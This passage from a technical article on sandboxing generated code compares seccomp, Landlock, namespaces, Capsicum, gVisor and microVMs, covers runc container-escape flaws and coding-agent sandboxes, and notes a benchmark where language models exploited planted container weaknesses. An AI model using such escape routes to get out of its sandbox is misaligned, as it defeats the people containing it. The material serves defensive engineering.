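Tokarev and Pearl recommend removing the dangerous functions from the compiled module if the product doesn't need them. This is better than hiding them from Python, since code can't call a function that isn't there. They also advise product teams to replace blocklists of Python modules with allowlists and to put the host in a separate process or container. The shop could avoid the problem more directly by using a build of Python for WASI, which has no function for running text as code in the host. It would first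 have to check that the libraries it wants are available for that build.

### Memory errors inside the module

Compiling a C program to WebAssembly doesn't remove its memory errors. According to *AndroWasm* (2026), Lehmann and colleagues showed in 2020 that overflows and similar bugs often stay exploitable. The runtime checks only that an access falls within the module's memory, so a write that runs past the end of one variable can change the next one.

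This matters less for generated code than one might expect, because the generated program already runs in the module and can call whatever the module imports. An attacker who corrupts the Python interpreter's memory controls the module, but gains something only if a restriction is enforced inside it, as with the blocklists of the seven products, or if one module serves several customers. The memory error that broke Monty would have been much less useful in WebAssembly, because the forged list could have pointed only to other bytes in the module.

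The module's output is still untrusted. *An Analysis of Modern Web Security Vulnerabilities Inside WebAssembly Applications* (2026) advises developers to validate values that cross from WebAssembly to JavaScript before relying on them. If the shop's tool displays the result on a web page, it should treat it as plain text, because a malicious program could print a script instead of a total.

### Faults in the runtime, endless loops and timing

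A bug in the runtime can break the first guarantee, because the runtime translates the module into machine code and a wrong translation may leave out a check. *AndroWasm* cites a 2023 bug in Wasmtime's code generator, CVE-2023-41880, as an example, though that bug made one arithmetic instruction give wrong results and didn't let a module escape. Wasmtime's *What is considered a security vulnerability?* classifies an incorrect value as an ordinary bug and an access outside the module's memory or its mapped folders as an escape. In browsers, attackers have achieved full escapes by chaining flaws in how WebAssembly handles tables and calls.

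WebAssembly also does not by itself stop a program that runs forever, and a module can use up the host's resources through functions it is allowed to call. *Exploring and Exploiting the Resource Isolation Attack Surface of WebAssembly Containers* (2025) analyses how attackers can break runtimes' limits on such use. The host needs to set its own limits on time, memory and disk space.

Code that shares a process with secrets may be able to extract them by measuring time. The best-known attacks of this kind, called Spectre, became public in January 2018. To save time, a processor predicts the result of a check and continues before the check finishes. If a module tries to read a byte beyond the end of its memory, the check will fail, but the processor may already have read the byte and used it to decide which part of the module's own memory to fetch next. The processor then discards the result,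 but the fetched part stays in its cache, a small store of recently used data. The module can time reads of its own memory, and the fastest read shows which part was fetched, which reveals the secret byte.

This attack needs no imports, so the host can't prevent it by choosing functions carefully, although withholding a precise clock can make the measurement harder. Compilers can add instructions that stop the processor from executing instructions speculatively at the riskiest points. Browsers also moved different websites into separate processes, because a module can't use this attack to read a secret that isn't mapped into its process.

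For the shop, a timing attack is less of a concern than an import that grants too much access. It matters more to a company that runs many customers' modules side by side. In either case, the host can keep passwords and other people's data out of the process that runs generated code. But as with Monty, code that breaks out of the runtime has the manager's ambient authority unless the operating system removes it.

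## Kernel namespaces, system-call filters and capability mode

The operating system can remove that authority because a process can do very little without the kernel. It can calculate, use its own memory and, on most Linux machines, read the clock. To open a file, make a connection or start another program, it has to make a system call, which is a request that the kernel can refuse.

### From source code to system calls

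The shop's scanner had trouble with the many ways to list a folder in Python. Here are four of them:

```python
os.listdir(".")
glob.os.listdir(".")
getattr(os, "list" + "dir")(".")
glob.glob("*")
```

On Linux, all four make the same two requests, roughly these:

```text
openat(current folder, ".")   returns a number for the folder, say 3
getdents64(3)                 returns the names of the files in it
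```

By the time the kernel receives a request, Python has decoded the strings, resolved the aliases and followed the references from one object to another. If the kernel shows this process a folder containing only `sales.csv`, all four lines find only that file. The same limit applies to machine code like numpy's, which Monty couldn't control, because that code still needs system calls to reach a file.

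However, the kernel can't determine a request's purpose. If the shop lets programs save reports in a folder, the kernel can't distinguish a correct report from a false one.

As with WebAssembly's imported functions, the sandbox enforces the policy if no system call the process is allowed to make can perform a forbidden operation. An ordinary process does not meet this condition, because it can open the payroll file with `openat`. The launcher, the program that sets up the sandbox, can block some calls with a filter and limit what the remaining calls can do with namespaces and file rules.

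### Starting a sandbox on Linux

Bubblewrap is a small launcher for Linux. The shop could use it like this:

```text
bwrap --unshare-all --clearenv \
  --ro-bind /usr /usr --symlink usr/lib /lib --symlink usr/lib64 /lib64 \
  --ro-bind shop/sales /data --ro-bind program.py /program.py \
  /usr/bin/python3 /program.py
```

`--unshare-all` creates new namespaces, `--clearenv` withholds the environment variables, and each `--ro-bind` makes one file or folder visible for reading only.

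The user namespace comes first because it is the only kind that a user can create without special privileges. Salaün (2026) explains in *Landlock* that a process in a new user namespace holds every Linux capability there, so it can create the other kinds. These capabilities apply only to things that belong to the namespace. The user namespace therefore protects very little by itself, but it lets the manager's ordinary account build the rest of the sandbox.

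A new mount namespace starts as a copy of the host's files, and Bubblewrap replaces the copy with an empty tree containing only what the command lists. If the generated program tries to open the payroll file or check its size, the kernel returns an error saying that no such file exists. The launcher thus enforces the policy "behaves as if a secret file did not exist", which a monitor couldn't enforce and a rewriter could. It does this by changing the files that the program finds, without changing the program. The program still has the manager's permissions over everything in the tree, so the read-only setting is needed to keep it from modifying those files.

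In a process namespace, the program sees only its own processes and can't interfere with the manager's browser. It can still use up the machine's memory and processor time, for which Linux has separate limits.

A new network namespace has no connection to the outside, so the program can't send the sales data over the internet. It may still reach other programs on the same machine through Unix sockets, many of which appear as files. If the launcher shares a folder that contains Docker's socket, the program can use it to start a container with access to any of the host's folders, which gives it nearly as much power as the host's administrator.

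The launcher then drops the Linux capabilities it held in the user namespace, so the program can't mount more files or reconfigure the network. The program could regain those capabilities by creating a nested user namespace, unless a later step prevents it.

Some Linux programs, such as `sudo`, run with the administrator's rights no matter who starts them. Once a process sets the `no_new_privs` flag, the kernel no longer grants those extra rights to anything the process starts. An unprivileged process must set the flag before the kernel accepts a filter or file rules from it. Otherwise a user could start a privileged program under restrictions that its developers hadn't expected, and Salaün warns that such a program could become a confused deputy. The flag doesn't stop a process from gaining capabilities by creating a user namespace.

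### What a seccomp filter can check

Seccomp lets a process install a filter, a short program that the kernel runs at every system call. The filter can allow the call, return an error or kill the process, and any child processes inherit it. The shop's filter could refuse `socket`, which a program needs to open a network connection, and `unshare`, which creates namespaces.

When the program opens the sales file, the filter receives something like

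```text
openat(current folder, 0x7f3a5c20e4b0, read only)
```

The long number is the memory address of the file's name. The filter can refuse to open files for writing, because the access mode is passed as a plain value. It can't tell `sales.csv` from `payroll.csv`, because a filter can't read what is stored at an address. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* explains that this prevents time-of-check to time-of-use attacks. If a filter could read the name, another part of the program might replace it after the check and before the kernel opened the file. A filter can't choose between servers either, because a server's network address is also stored in memory.

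A filter can also approve the wrong system call, much as the `math.floor = len` trick made an approved name refer to a different function. Some processors accept system calls under two numbering schemes, and the same number can mean a different call in each. A filter that checks only the number may therefore approve a call that its author meant to refuse. The filter must also block programs from using `ptrace`, a debugging feature, because one of seccomp's modes passes a call to a debugger for inspection, and the kernel doesn't run the filter again if the debugger changes the call.

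System-call filtering is meant to reduce the amount of kernel code a program can reach, and the Linux kernel documentation states that it "isn't a sandbox". Most programs never use most system calls, and any call may contain a bug.

### Landlock's file rules

Landlock can restrict access to particular folders, which seccomp can't do because it can't reliably check file names. Each rule lists the actions that a process may perform in a folder, such as reading in `/data`, or reading and executing in `/usr`. The kernel applies the rule to the file it has found, so a process can't evade the rule by changing the name in memory afterwards. A process can add more rules later but can't remove any.

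Landlock mostly repeats the protection the shop already gets from the mount namespace, but the overlap is useful if the launcher shares a folder by mistake. The launcher has to finish mounting before it applies Landlock's file restrictions, because a process under them can't mount anything. If the launcher installs the seccomp filter before Landlock, the filter has to allow the three system calls that set up Landlock.

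Landlock also works without namespaces, but a program can then do more. Landlock doesn't yet control the system calls that read a file's size and dates or change its permissions. If the payroll were visible, a program could find out when the manager last changed it, or lock the manager out of it. Files that were open before the restriction are exempt. The network rules are based on port numbers, so permission to use port 443, the usual one for secure websites, covers every such site. The rules cover only TCP and UDP, the two most common protocols, so a program may be able to connect with another one.

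The launcher must also list each kind of action that it wants Landlock to control, and Landlock permits any kind that isn't on the list. The launcher therefore provides an allowlist of folders but a blocklist of actions. This design protects existing programs, which would break if a new version of Linux started controlling more actions by default. But a launcher written before the network rules existed will not restrict the network, even on a new kernel.

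Salaün advises developers to apply whatever restrictions the running kernel supports and continue without the rest. His example code continues even if Landlock is missing. This is sensible for a photo viewer that restricts itself in case it has a bug, because partial protection is better than none. It is poor advice for the shop, which can decline to run the generated program. PraisonAI took the same approach with untrusted code when it silently fell back to an ordinary process.

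### Capsicum

These mechanisms all let a process keep using names while changing or checking what the names lead to. *Capsicum* (Watson, Anderson and colleagues, 2010) took most of the names away by adding a capability mode to FreeBSD, a Unix-like operating system. Once a process enters this mode, it can't look up a file by its path, a server by its address or another process by its number. Any processes it starts are also in capability mode, and none of them can leave it.

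File descriptors remain. These are the numbers by which a process refers to its open files and connections, like the 3 in the earlier example. A descriptor is close to being a capability, because the kernel keeps the list of what each number stands for and a process can't invent an entry. But ordinary descriptors allow too much, since a process that has opened a file only for reading may still be able to use the descriptor to change the file's permissions. Capsicum therefore attaches to a descriptor a set of rights chosen from about 60. A process can reduce the rights it passes on but can't add to them.

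For the shop, the steps would be

```text
sales = open("sales.csv")
limit sales to reading and moving within the file
enter capability mode
total(sales)
```

This works like the function in the section on object-capability languages, except that the kernel enforces the restriction. The program can still follow references from one Python object to another, and may well reach the real `open`. It can call `open("payroll.csv")`, but the kernel refuses to look up the filename.

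A descriptor for a folder lets a process open the files beneath it, much as WASI's numbered folders do. Capsicum refuses every path that contains `..`, the Unix name for the parent folder, because two cooperating sandboxes could defeat a check that only stopped paths from leaving the shared folder. They could do this by moving folders while the kernel was following the path.

#### One place to check

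A seccomp filter checks a system call as it enters the kernel, before the kernel has determined what the call involves. Capsicum, by Watson and colleagues, makes most of its checks later, in two internal FreeBSD functions. One turns any path into a file, and the other turns a descriptor into an open object. For example, one system call runs a program from a descriptor and takes no path, but the program's file contains the path of a helper that the kernel also has to open. Capsicum's check on paths catches this, even though the helper's path isn't in the call's arguments.

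The team also changed the descriptor function so that all kernel code calling it had to declare which rights it needed. The compiler then reported any place they had missed. This comes closer than a list of calls can to meeting Anderson's requirement that the monitor always be invoked. It does not help meet his requirement that people be able to analyse the monitor completely, since the FreeBSD kernel had 3.8 million lines of code.

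#### What the programs needed

Adapting `tcpdump`, which displays network traffic, took two lines of code at first. The program opens what it needs at the start and then runs in a loop, so the team had it enter capability mode just before the loop. Server name lookups then failed because the library that handles them didn't open its settings file until the first lookup. Python would have the same problem, since it looks for the `csv` library when a program reaches the line `import csv`. The shop's tool would have to import the library before entering capability mode or pass in a descriptor for the library folder.

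The two-line version of `tcpdump` also kept its connection to the user's terminal, so a hijacked copy could have read what the user typed. A few more lines of code removed the right to read from the terminal. A process can use a descriptor it inherited by accident just as it can use one it was meant to have, so someone has to check which descriptors it holds.

Moving the risky part of the compression program `gzip` into a separate process took 409 new lines, about 16% of the program's size. The new version seemed faster than the old one until the team discovered that they had forgotten to pass along the compression level. After the fix, it took 2.37 milliseconds longer to start than the old version, whatever the size of the file. Each operation on a restricted descriptor took about 0.06 microseconds longer.

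Google's Chromium browser offered a broader comparison, because its developers had already written a different sandbox for nearly every system it ran on.

| Sandbox in Chromium, 2010 | Lines of code | What the team criticised |
|---|---|---|
| Windows access lists | 22,350 | Connections and many USB sticks have no access lists, so they stay open |
| Linux `chroot`, which changes the top folder | 605 | The network stays open, and a helper runs with full privileges |
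| macOS Seatbelt | 560 | The policy is broad, and developers write it separately from the program |
| SELinux, rules set by a Linux administrator | 200 | All the sandboxes share one set of rights and can interfere with each other |
| Linux seccomp | 11,301 | The policy let the sandbox read any file |
| FreeBSD Capsicum | 100 | Developers must limit each inherited descriptor |

The comparison favours Capsicum somewhat, partly because its designers made it. Chromium was also already split into processes that passed descriptors to each other; otherwise 100 lines wouldn't have been enough. Seccomp in 2010 didn't yet have the filters described above. It allowed only reading, writing and exiting, so Chromium needed thousands of lines to forward every other call.

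### Namespaces compared with capability mode

| | Namespaces | Capability mode |
|---|---|---|
| Denied by default | Whatever the launcher leaves out of the new view | Every lookup by a global name |
| How a program gets access | The launcher puts a folder or socket into the view, and the program uses its name | The host opens the object and passes a descriptor with chosen rights |
| What developers must rewrite | Usually nothing in the program | Any code that opens things by name after the start |
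| What stays shared | The kernel, and any resource without its own namespace | The kernel, and every inherited descriptor |
| How it fails | An extra folder or socket works without any warning | A missing right causes an error, but an extra descriptor works without any warning |

Namespaces are the better choice when generated code uses existing software. A coding agent runs compilers, test suites and package managers, which open thousands of files by name, and rewriting all these programs is impractical. With namespaces, a launcher can give them a file system that looks complete in a few lines of code.

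Capability mode suits the shop's task better. The program needs one file, the host knows which one, and the model can write a function that receives the file. If the host forgets to grant a right, the program produces an error that somebody will notice, as fail-safe defaults require. Capability mode also offers finer rights than namespaces, which Salaün notes weren't designed for access control and lack fine-grained restrictions. *A Comparison of Unix Sandboxing Techniques* (Jonathan Anderson, 2017) gives a similar reason for moving beyond the older Unix controls, which protected users from each other, while people now want to share a single contact or let someone else manage one calendar.

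Linux never adopted Capsicum, so it isn't a practical option for most products. A Linux launcher can provide some of the same protection by opening the sales file itself and passing only the file descriptor into a sandbox whose file system doesn't contain the sales folder.

### The shared kernel and runc

A container is a program packaged with the files it needs and started in its own namespaces, usually behind a seccomp filter. All containers on a machine share the host's kernel. If code in one container exploits a bug in a permitted system call, it may take over the kernel, and with it the host and every other container.

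The best-known container escapes exploited runc, the program that Docker and many similar tools use to set up containers, and needed no kernel bug. runc often has high privileges while it handles files that an attacker may have prepared.

| Flaw | Year | What went wrong | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2019-5736 | 2019 | A container could overwrite runc's own program file on the host | runc works from a protected copy of itself |
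| CVE-2019-16884 | 2019 | runc wrote a security label to a fake file, so the label had no effect | runc checks that the file is one of the kernel's own |
| CVE-2024-21626 | 2024 | runc left a host folder open when it started a container | runc closes the folder and checks where the container starts |
| CVE-2025-31133 | 2025 | runc exposed a kernel setting while trying to hide it | versions 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3 |
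| CVE-2025-52565 | 2025 | runc made the same mistake while connecting the console | the same versions |
| CVE-2025-52881 | 2025 | runc wrote a setting to the wrong kernel file | the same versions |

The flaw of 2024 was an inherited descriptor, the kind of leak that Watson and colleagues had found in `tcpdump` 14 years earlier.

The three flaws of November 2025 all involve `/proc`, a folder of virtual files through which Linux reports and accepts settings. Some of these settings apply to the whole machine. One specifies a program that the kernel runs with full privileges on the host after a crash, so a container that can change it controls the host. runc hides sensitive files by covering them with an empty one. Sarai (2025), in *runc container breakouts via procfs writes*, explains that an attacker could replace the empty file with a link to another setting, which runc would then make writable.

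CVE-2025-52881 follows the same pattern as PraisonAI's patches. A 2019 fix made runc check that it was writing a container's label to a real kernel file. In 2025 researchers showed that a container could redirect the write to a different real kernel file, which passed the check. Ubuntu's *USN-7851-1* (2025) describes the 2019 fix as incomplete. runc's developers had known this was possible, had mentioned it at conferences, and were working on a thorough fix when the reports arrived. They released more than 20 patches and examined every other place where runc writes to a file. According to Sarai, two similar programs, crun and youki, appeared to have the same kind of flaw.

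Labels determine which rules AppArmor and SELinux, two optional Linux security systems, apply to a container. The default AppArmor rules block CVE-2025-31133, and the default SELinux rules should block CVE-2025-52565. But both defences depend on runc writing the label correctly, and an attacker could bypass both by using CVE-2025-52881 to stop the label from taking effect.

To exploit these three flaws, an attacker needs control over how the container starts, through either a prepared image (the package of files) or a Dockerfile (the recipe for building an image). If the shop builds its own image and passes in only the generated Python program, the program can't use these flaws to escape. A coding agent is more exposed because it routinely writes and builds Dockerfiles.

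### Unprivileged user namespaces

Running containers in a user namespace would have blocked attacks through two of the three flaws of 2025, provided that the host's administrator account wasn't mapped into the namespace. The kernel then treats the container's administrator as an ordinary user when that account tries to change a machine-wide setting. For the third flaw, Sarai recommends running runc itself without administrator rights. The maintainers of LXC, another container system, consider containers without a user namespace fundamentally insecure, so they don't treat escapes from them as security flaws.

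But user namespaces also expose more kernel code to attack. A hostile program can create one as easily as a launcher can, and it then holds all the Linux capabilities inside that namespace. It can have the kernel mount file systems and configure networks there, which otherwise only an administrator could do. Any program can therefore try to exploit bugs in code that only an administrator could reach before.

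Disabling unprivileged user namespaces removes this danger but breaks sandboxes that depend on them. The traditional substitute is a helper program with full privileges, like the one in Chromium's `chroot` sandbox, but a bug in the helper can give an attacker those privileges.

It is usually better for the launcher to create its namespaces and then stop the generated program from creating more. A seccomp filter can block those attempts. Landlock's documentation of October 2026 also describes rules for namespaces and for Linux capabilities. Salaün recommends using both kinds of rules, since restricting only one leaves a way to reach the extra kernel code. The Landlock rules need a recent kernel, so a launcher has to check that they are available.

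### The local sandboxes of coding agents

Coding agents have brought these mechanisms to programmers' own computers. Anthropic's Claude Code at first asked for permission before it changed a file, ran most commands or used the network. InfoQ (2026) reports that users approved about 93% of these requests. Most of the requests were presumably harmless, so this rate doesn't prove that users had stopped reading them, but someone who approves nearly every request is likely to miss a rare harmful one.

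Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a sandbox that replaces most permission prompts. It uses Bubblewrap on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS, and it covers every program that a command starts. By default, a command can change files only in the current working directory. It can reach the internet only through a Unix socket connected to a proxy outside the sandbox, which prompts the user about unfamiliar sites.

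Anthropic argues that limits on file access and network access depend on each other. A hijacked agent could send the user's secret keys to an attacker if there were no network limit, and without the file limit it could regain network access by changing something outside the sandbox. The argument is strong, particularly because blocking changes to a file doesn't stop a program from reading it.

In the company's own use, the sandbox reduced permission requests by 84%. This shows that most of the agent's work fits within the sandbox's limits, but not how well the sandbox would withstand an attack.

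Anthropic's setup instructions for Linux list the seccomp filter as optional. The filter blocks Unix sockets, so without it a command could presumably connect to any socket it can see. A developer's machine quite likely has a Docker socket.

OpenAI's Codex works in a similar way. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, commands on the user's machine have no network access by default and can write only to the workspace, which includes the project folder and temporary folders. Some folders inside the workspace remain read-only, including `.git`, where Git keeps its version-control records. Git can run scripts stored in `.git`, so a command that could write there could leave a script that the developer later runs outside the sandbox. Ordinary project files, such as build scripts, carry the same risk, but the agent has to be able to write to them.

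In November 2025, *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) described Codex's Linux sandbox as a combination of Landlock and seccomp. OpenAI has since replaced Landlock with Bubblewrap as the default. Bubblewrap can hide files completely, but it needs namespaces, which a Docker container may forbid. In that case, OpenAI advises users to set up the container as the boundary and run Codex in `danger-full-access` mode, which turns off Codex's own sandbox. A malicious project could then take anything in the container, including the user's Codex credentials, so OpenAI limits this advice to trusted projects.

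Both agents let a user approve an action that the sandbox would otherwise block, so the protection still depends partly on the user's decisions. Codex can also send approval requests to a second agent for review. For its own staff, OpenAI permits only the two modes that keep the sandbox on and restricts which sites Codex may contact.

Anthropic doesn't use this kind of sandbox for all its products. Willison (2026) notes that claude.ai runs code under gVisor and that Claude Cowork uses a full virtual machine, even though Cowork, like Claude Code, runs on the user's computer. Claude Code works with the developer's compilers and project files, which are much easier to share with a process that uses the same kernel.

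## Sandboxes with a separate kernel

Containers share the host's Linux kernel, and people keep finding flaws in it. Andronchik and Lokhmakov count about 3,500 published in the two years to May 2026 (*AI Code Sandboxes*, 2026). Many of these presumably lie in code that a sandboxed program can't reach, but an attacker needs only one suitable flaw.

Two designs put a second kernel between the program and the host. gVisor, from Google, handles the program's system calls in a kernel that runs as an ordinary process. A microVM gives the program its own copy of Linux inside a small virtual machine.

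### How gVisor and microVMs work

gVisor's kernel is called the Sentry. When a generated program makes a system call, gVisor diverts it to the Sentry, which does the work itself where it can. If the program asks for the kernel's version, for example, the Sentry returns `4.19.0-gvisor`, whatever the host is running.

The Sentry makes its own system calls to the host for some things, such as reading files. A seccomp filter limits it to 84 different system calls. An attacker who knows of a bug in the host kernel therefore can't call the faulty code directly. The attacker has to get the Sentry to make the right call with the right arguments, or take over the Sentry first.

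The Sentry doesn't implement all of Linux. It returns an error for `io_uring` and `userfaultfd`, two features that have helped attackers exploit the kernel. A harmless program that depends on one of them won't run either.

In a microVM, the program makes its system calls to a guest kernel, which is usually ordinary Linux. The processor keeps the guest's memory separate from the host's, with the help of KVM, the part of the host's Linux kernel that manages virtual machines. A program called the virtual machine monitor imitates the hardware that the guest kernel expects. A traditional monitor imitates a whole computer. Firecracker, a monitor that Amazon built for its Lambda service, provides network and disk devices but no BIOS, USB or graphics, according to *Profiling the Energy Consumption of Serverless Functions with Joule Profiler* (2026). With fewer devices, the machine starts faster and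 there is less code to attack.

An attacker who takes over the guest kernel controls only the virtual machine. To get out, the attacker also needs a flaw in KVM, the monitor or the processor.

### One file read in three sandboxes

Suppose the shop's program has opened `sales.csv` and reads the first 4,096 bytes. The request takes these routes:

```text
container   program → host kernel → sales.csv
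gVisor      program → Sentry → Gofer → host kernel → sales.csv
microVM     program → guest kernel → Firecracker → host kernel → disk image
```

In the container, the host kernel receives the program's own system call. It checks the request, finds the data and copies it into the program's memory.

In gVisor, the Sentry receives a system call from the program and checks it against its own list of the program's open files. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) describes a separate process, the Gofer, that passes file requests on to the host. The host kernel receives only requests from gVisor's processes.

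For the microVM, the shop first copies `sales.csv`, but not the payroll, into a disk image, a single file on the host that the guest treats as a disk. The guest kernel finds the data on this disk, say in the eight 512-byte sectors starting at number 2,048, and requests those sectors from Firecracker. Firecracker reads the same range from the image and puts the bytes in the guest's memory. It has to check that the range lies within the image and that the destination belongs to the guest. It doesn't handle any filenames during the read, so the tricks with paths and links that have caused trouble elsewhere don't apply.

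| Sandbox | Code that must be correct to protect the host |
|---|---|
| Container | runc, and the host kernel's code behind every system call the program may make |
| gVisor | the Sentry, the Gofer, and the host kernel's code behind the calls they make |
| MicroVM | KVM, the monitor, and the host kernel's code behind the calls the monitor makes (and the processor itself) |

A single flaw in the new layer isn't always enough to compromise the host. An attacker who takes over the Sentry still faces its 84-call filter, and Firecracker has a filter that permits only 55 calls. Not every product has this second barrier. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that microsandbox's monitor, libkrun, had no filter and ran with the host administrator's full rights. An attacker who took control of libkrun would presumably control the whole host.

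### Five products on one server

Andronchik and Lokhmakov installed five products on the same Ubuntu server and created a sandbox in each with its default settings. They compared how much of the host each sandbox uses, what it reveals about the host, which further defences a user can add, which flaws people have published, how quickly fixes arrive, and how thoroughly developers use random input to test the engine (the underlying software that does the isolating, such as Firecracker). The study assumes one organisation running hostile code on its own machine. It leaves out attacks between customers who share a server, and timing attacks like Spectre.

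| Product | Engine | Distinct host system calls under heavy load | Host details leaked (28 probes) | Exploit-related features reachable (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arrakis | Cloud Hypervisor (microVM) | 8 | 1 | 12 |
| e2b | Firecracker (microVM) | 13 | 0 | 7 |
| microsandbox | libkrun (microVM) | 25 | 0 | 11 |
| gVisor | gVisor | 41 | 2 | 5 |
| Daytona | runc (container) | 62 | 10 | 11 |

For the column on system calls, the team started Python 100 times, loading pandas and numpy each time, and recorded which calls the sandbox's process made to the host. Firecracker made the same 13 kinds of call in this test as in a much lighter one that printed a word 100 times. The guest kernel handles Python's system calls, so a more complicated program hardly changes which calls reach the host. gVisor made 33 kinds of call in the lighter test and 41 with Python, because some of Python's calls lead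 the Sentry to make new kinds of call to the host.

Under the heavy load, gVisor made 1.3 million calls and Firecracker made about 17,000, but these totals are misleading because the trace couldn't record the calls that programs made inside the microVM.

The leaks also have different causes. arrakis revealed the processor's model because of a default setting that users can change. gVisor revealed the host's total memory and the name of its hardware because the Sentry doesn't yet hide those two values. Daytona's container revealed, among other things, the kernel version and the disks' serial numbers, which would let an attacker recognise the same machine later. Most of Daytona's leaks occur because the container shares the host's kernel. Its total can vary between runs, since one of its ten leaks didn't appear in an earlier run.

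Daytona runs its containers in Docker's privileged mode, which switches off Docker's default seccomp filter and AppArmor rules, so its results don't represent containers in general. A container with those defences would probably have done better, although Docker's default filter still permits 361 system calls unconditionally.

### Reachable and exploitable features

arrakis, a microVM product, has the worst result in the last column. Each of the 14 probes tries a feature that attackers have used in a known family of exploits. Nine are system calls, three open a device, and two write to a sensitive kernel file. A feature counts as reachable if the kernel passes the request to the code responsible for it. That code may contain no flaw, or only flaws that somebody fixed years ago, so a reachable feature isn't necessarily exploitable.

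The count also doesn't show whether the program has reached the host's kernel or a guest's. microsandbox and Daytona both score 11, but an attacker who exploits one of those features in Daytona controls the host's kernel, while the same exploit in microsandbox gives control of only the guest's kernel and leaves the attacker inside the virtual machine.

arrakis reaches 12 partly because its guest can open `/dev/kvm`, the device through which programs create virtual machines. The team sent it three harmless queries and received real answers, including that it could run a machine with six virtual processors. They deliberately didn't create one. This feature deserves more concern than most of the others, because running one virtual machine inside another usually involves the host's KVM. Even so, nobody has demonstrated an escape from arrakis this way.

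e2b's lower score is more likely to come from how e2b has configured its guest than from Firecracker's strict filter, the explanation Andronchik and Lokhmakov give. Their explanation is doubtful because the filter restricts the calls Firecracker makes to the host, while the program's calls go to the guest kernel.

### Defences that users can add

The team also looked at seven Linux defences, including seccomp, AppArmor and user namespaces. gVisor had four on by default, e2b two, arrakis and Daytona one each, and microsandbox none. Andronchik and Lokhmakov advise against comparing these counts across designs. gVisor relies on these defences for its basic isolation, while a microVM adds them to a boundary that the processor already enforces.

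Instead, they compare the products by how many of the defences a user can't add without changing the source code. The count is zero for the three microVM products, one for gVisor and five for Daytona. Four of Daytona's five result from privileged mode. The team got these counts by reading the source code and didn't check that each product still runs with the extra defences on.

### Published flaws and fuzzing

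A small interface limits what an attacker can reach, but the code behind it can still have flaws. Andronchik and Lokhmakov searched public records for the engines' flaws over 24 months. They also looked for evidence of fuzzing, which tests a program by feeding it many random or malformed inputs.

| Engine | Flaws published, May 2024 to May 2026 | Flaws that might allow an escape | Public fuzzing |
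|---|---|---|---|
| Firecracker | 2 | 2 | none |
| Cloud Hypervisor | 2 | 1 | 18 tests, which the project compiles but doesn't run |
| libkrun | 0 | 0 | none |
| gVisor | 3 | 0 | continuous, with public results |
| runc | 4 | 4 | two tests of a narrow part of the code |

Firecracker has the strictest filter of the five, yet both its flaws crossed the boundary. One let a guest write outside the permitted area of Firecracker's memory. The other could cause the helper program that confines Firecracker to overwrite a file on the host through a link. A system call filter doesn't fix mistakes in the monitor's own code. Nobody has published a complete escape based on the memory flaw, and an attacker would have to get past other protections to build one.

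libkrun has no published flaws, but that may only mean nobody has looked. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found no public fuzzing of it and no academic study, so they leave it out of their ranking on published flaws. They consider it the riskiest of the engines in this respect, because nothing public shows how many flaws remain. Conversely, a longer list can be a sign of more searching.

Cloud Hypervisor's most serious flaw might have been found sooner if the project's automatic checks had run an existing test. The flaw was in the code for virtual disks, and according to its advisory, an attacker could use it for a full escape. One of the project's 18 fuzzing tests already covered that code, but the checks only confirmed that the test still compiled. A security auditor from another project, Qubes OS, found the flaw by hand.

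None of the three microVM engines has continuous public fuzzing. Amazon may well test Firecracker privately, but customers can't check.

### Patch lag

The developers of Firecracker, Cloud Hypervisor and runc nearly always published a flaw and its fix on the same day. This is weak evidence of how fast they work, since they had agreed to keep the flaw secret until the fix was ready. Google fixes gVisor's flaws first and publishes them much later. For the four most recent flaws, it released the fixed version 165 to 458 days before the public notice.

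The longest delays came from the products. Each product picks a version of its engine, and somebody has to update that choice.

- arrakis had used the same version of Cloud Hypervisor for 471 days, while the project released 12 newer ones. It lacked the fixes for both published flaws, including the possible escape.
- e2b's version for customers' own servers had used the same Firecracker build by default for 399 days, and had lacked the fix for the memory flaw for at least 44. e2b doesn't disclose which version its cloud service runs.
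- microsandbox updated libkrun every one to three months.
- gVisor's users get each new version directly from the project.
- Daytona's default installation got a current runc from Docker, with all the published fixes.

The container product was therefore more up to date than two of the microVM products, although it had the weakest isolation. This depended on the installation, because Ubuntu's own runc package lacked the fixes for the three escapes of November 2025. Ubuntu judged them too intrusive to add to that version.

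These figures are for May 2026, and a single update would change any of them. Andronchik and Lokhmakov compared version numbers and didn't try to exploit the flaws, so a missing fix doesn't prove that an attacker could have escaped from that product.

### Why the study has no overall winner

Andronchik and Lokhmakov do not combine the six axes into one score. A total would require deciding how many leaked details are worth one missed patch, and that depends on the user's priorities. They instead ask four practical questions: how hard it is to escape, how much a program can learn about the host, whether a user can add defences, and whether fixes arrive promptly. No product did well on all four. Only gVisor passed the question about escapes without reservations, and Daytona passed only the question about fixes.

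The researchers also hadn't yet studied how the products handle network access and passwords, and they think those results could reverse a ranking. For the shop, which runs its own programs on its own machine, escapes and fixes matter most, and gVisor had the best record on both at the time. A company that runs many customers' programs on one server would need evidence that the researchers deliberately left out.

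### Testing a deployment with SandboxEval

A company may change a product's default settings. SandboxEval uses 51 tests to check a particular installation from the inside. Rabin and colleagues wrote the tests by hand in Python, and the tests require only that the sandbox runs Linux.

It is sometimes acceptable for a test to succeed in reading something. Many programs need the time zone, for instance, and secure containers routinely reveal it. Rabin and colleagues suggest using the list to discuss what a program needs, then comparing the results with what the configuration was supposed to do. The shop could write down in advance that the program may find and read the sales file, and that all eight attempts at outside communication must fail. It could then rerun the tests after every update. The tests include filling the disk and shutting the system down, so the shop should try them on a spare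 machine first.

Some test results mean different things in different types of sandbox. For example, a test that tries to gain administrator rights may succeed in a microVM because arrakis and microsandbox run programs as the guest's administrator by default. That gives the program power over a disposable virtual machine but not over the host. The same result in a privileged container would be alarming.

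SandboxEval checks settings and doesn't test for unknown flaws in the kernel or the monitor. SandboxEscapeBench, a 2026 benchmark, so far covers only containers. Language models exploited known weaknesses that the testers had planted in them, and a later model saturated the public set.

### Start-up time, speed and memory

A second kernel takes time to start. *Nanvix* (2026) measured the time from starting a sandbox with a tiny web server in it to getting the first reply, and then the round-trip time for later requests.

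| Sandbox | First reply (median) | Later round trip (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary process | 3 ms | 0.12 ms |
| gVisor | 161 ms | 0.39 ms |
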